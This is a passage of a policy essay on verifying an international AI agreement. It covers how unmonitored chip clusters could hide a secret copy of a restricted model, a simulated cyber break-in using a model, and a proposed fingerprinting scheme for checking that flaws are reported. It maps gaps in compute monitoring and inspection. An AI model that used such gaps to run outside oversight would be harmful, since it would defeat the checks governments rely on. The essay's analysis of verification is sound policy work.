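All these checks apply only to computers that inspectors know about. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets people keep groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 can hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for a leading open-weight model of about one terabyte. If a restricted model is of similar size, an intelligence agency could run a secret copy on unmonitored chips. AISI's fastest simulated break-in with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $50 in computing, which suggests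 that a serious attack doesn't need a large data centre.

Governments could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to visit far more sites, including the military ones that states are least willing to open. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a missile silo is much harder to hide than a copy of a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to help verify many kinds of claims, and these may be the best way to learn of a secret copy.

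Since no inspection can rule out offensive use, an agreement might work better if it made flaws less useful as weapons. Suppose an American team finds 100 flaws in a browser that both the United States and China use. The team sends each report to the browser's maker and gives a joint office a cryptographic fingerprint of the report, like those Anthropic already publishes in its public ledger. Once a patch is out, the team reveals the report, and China can check that the team reported the flaw promptly.

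China could also scan the same browser with its own model. If it found 50 flaws and the American team had reported 45 of them, it would have some reason to believe that the team wasn't withholding many. If the team had reported only 10, China would have reason to ask about the rest. The comparison can't reveal flaws that only the stronger American model can find, and those are the ones an attacker would most want to keep. Still, each patch would remove a flaw that either country could have used in an attack, even if one or both were hiding others. This scheme is a suggestion and isn't part of any existing draft.

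The agreement would also have to hold when one country accuses the other of an attack. If a country's power grid failed during the halt, its government might blame the other country's retained model before anyone had evidence. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as places for private talks in an AI-related cyber crisis. Such talks could give investigators time to find out whether the cause was a restricted model, an old open-weight one or a faulty update.
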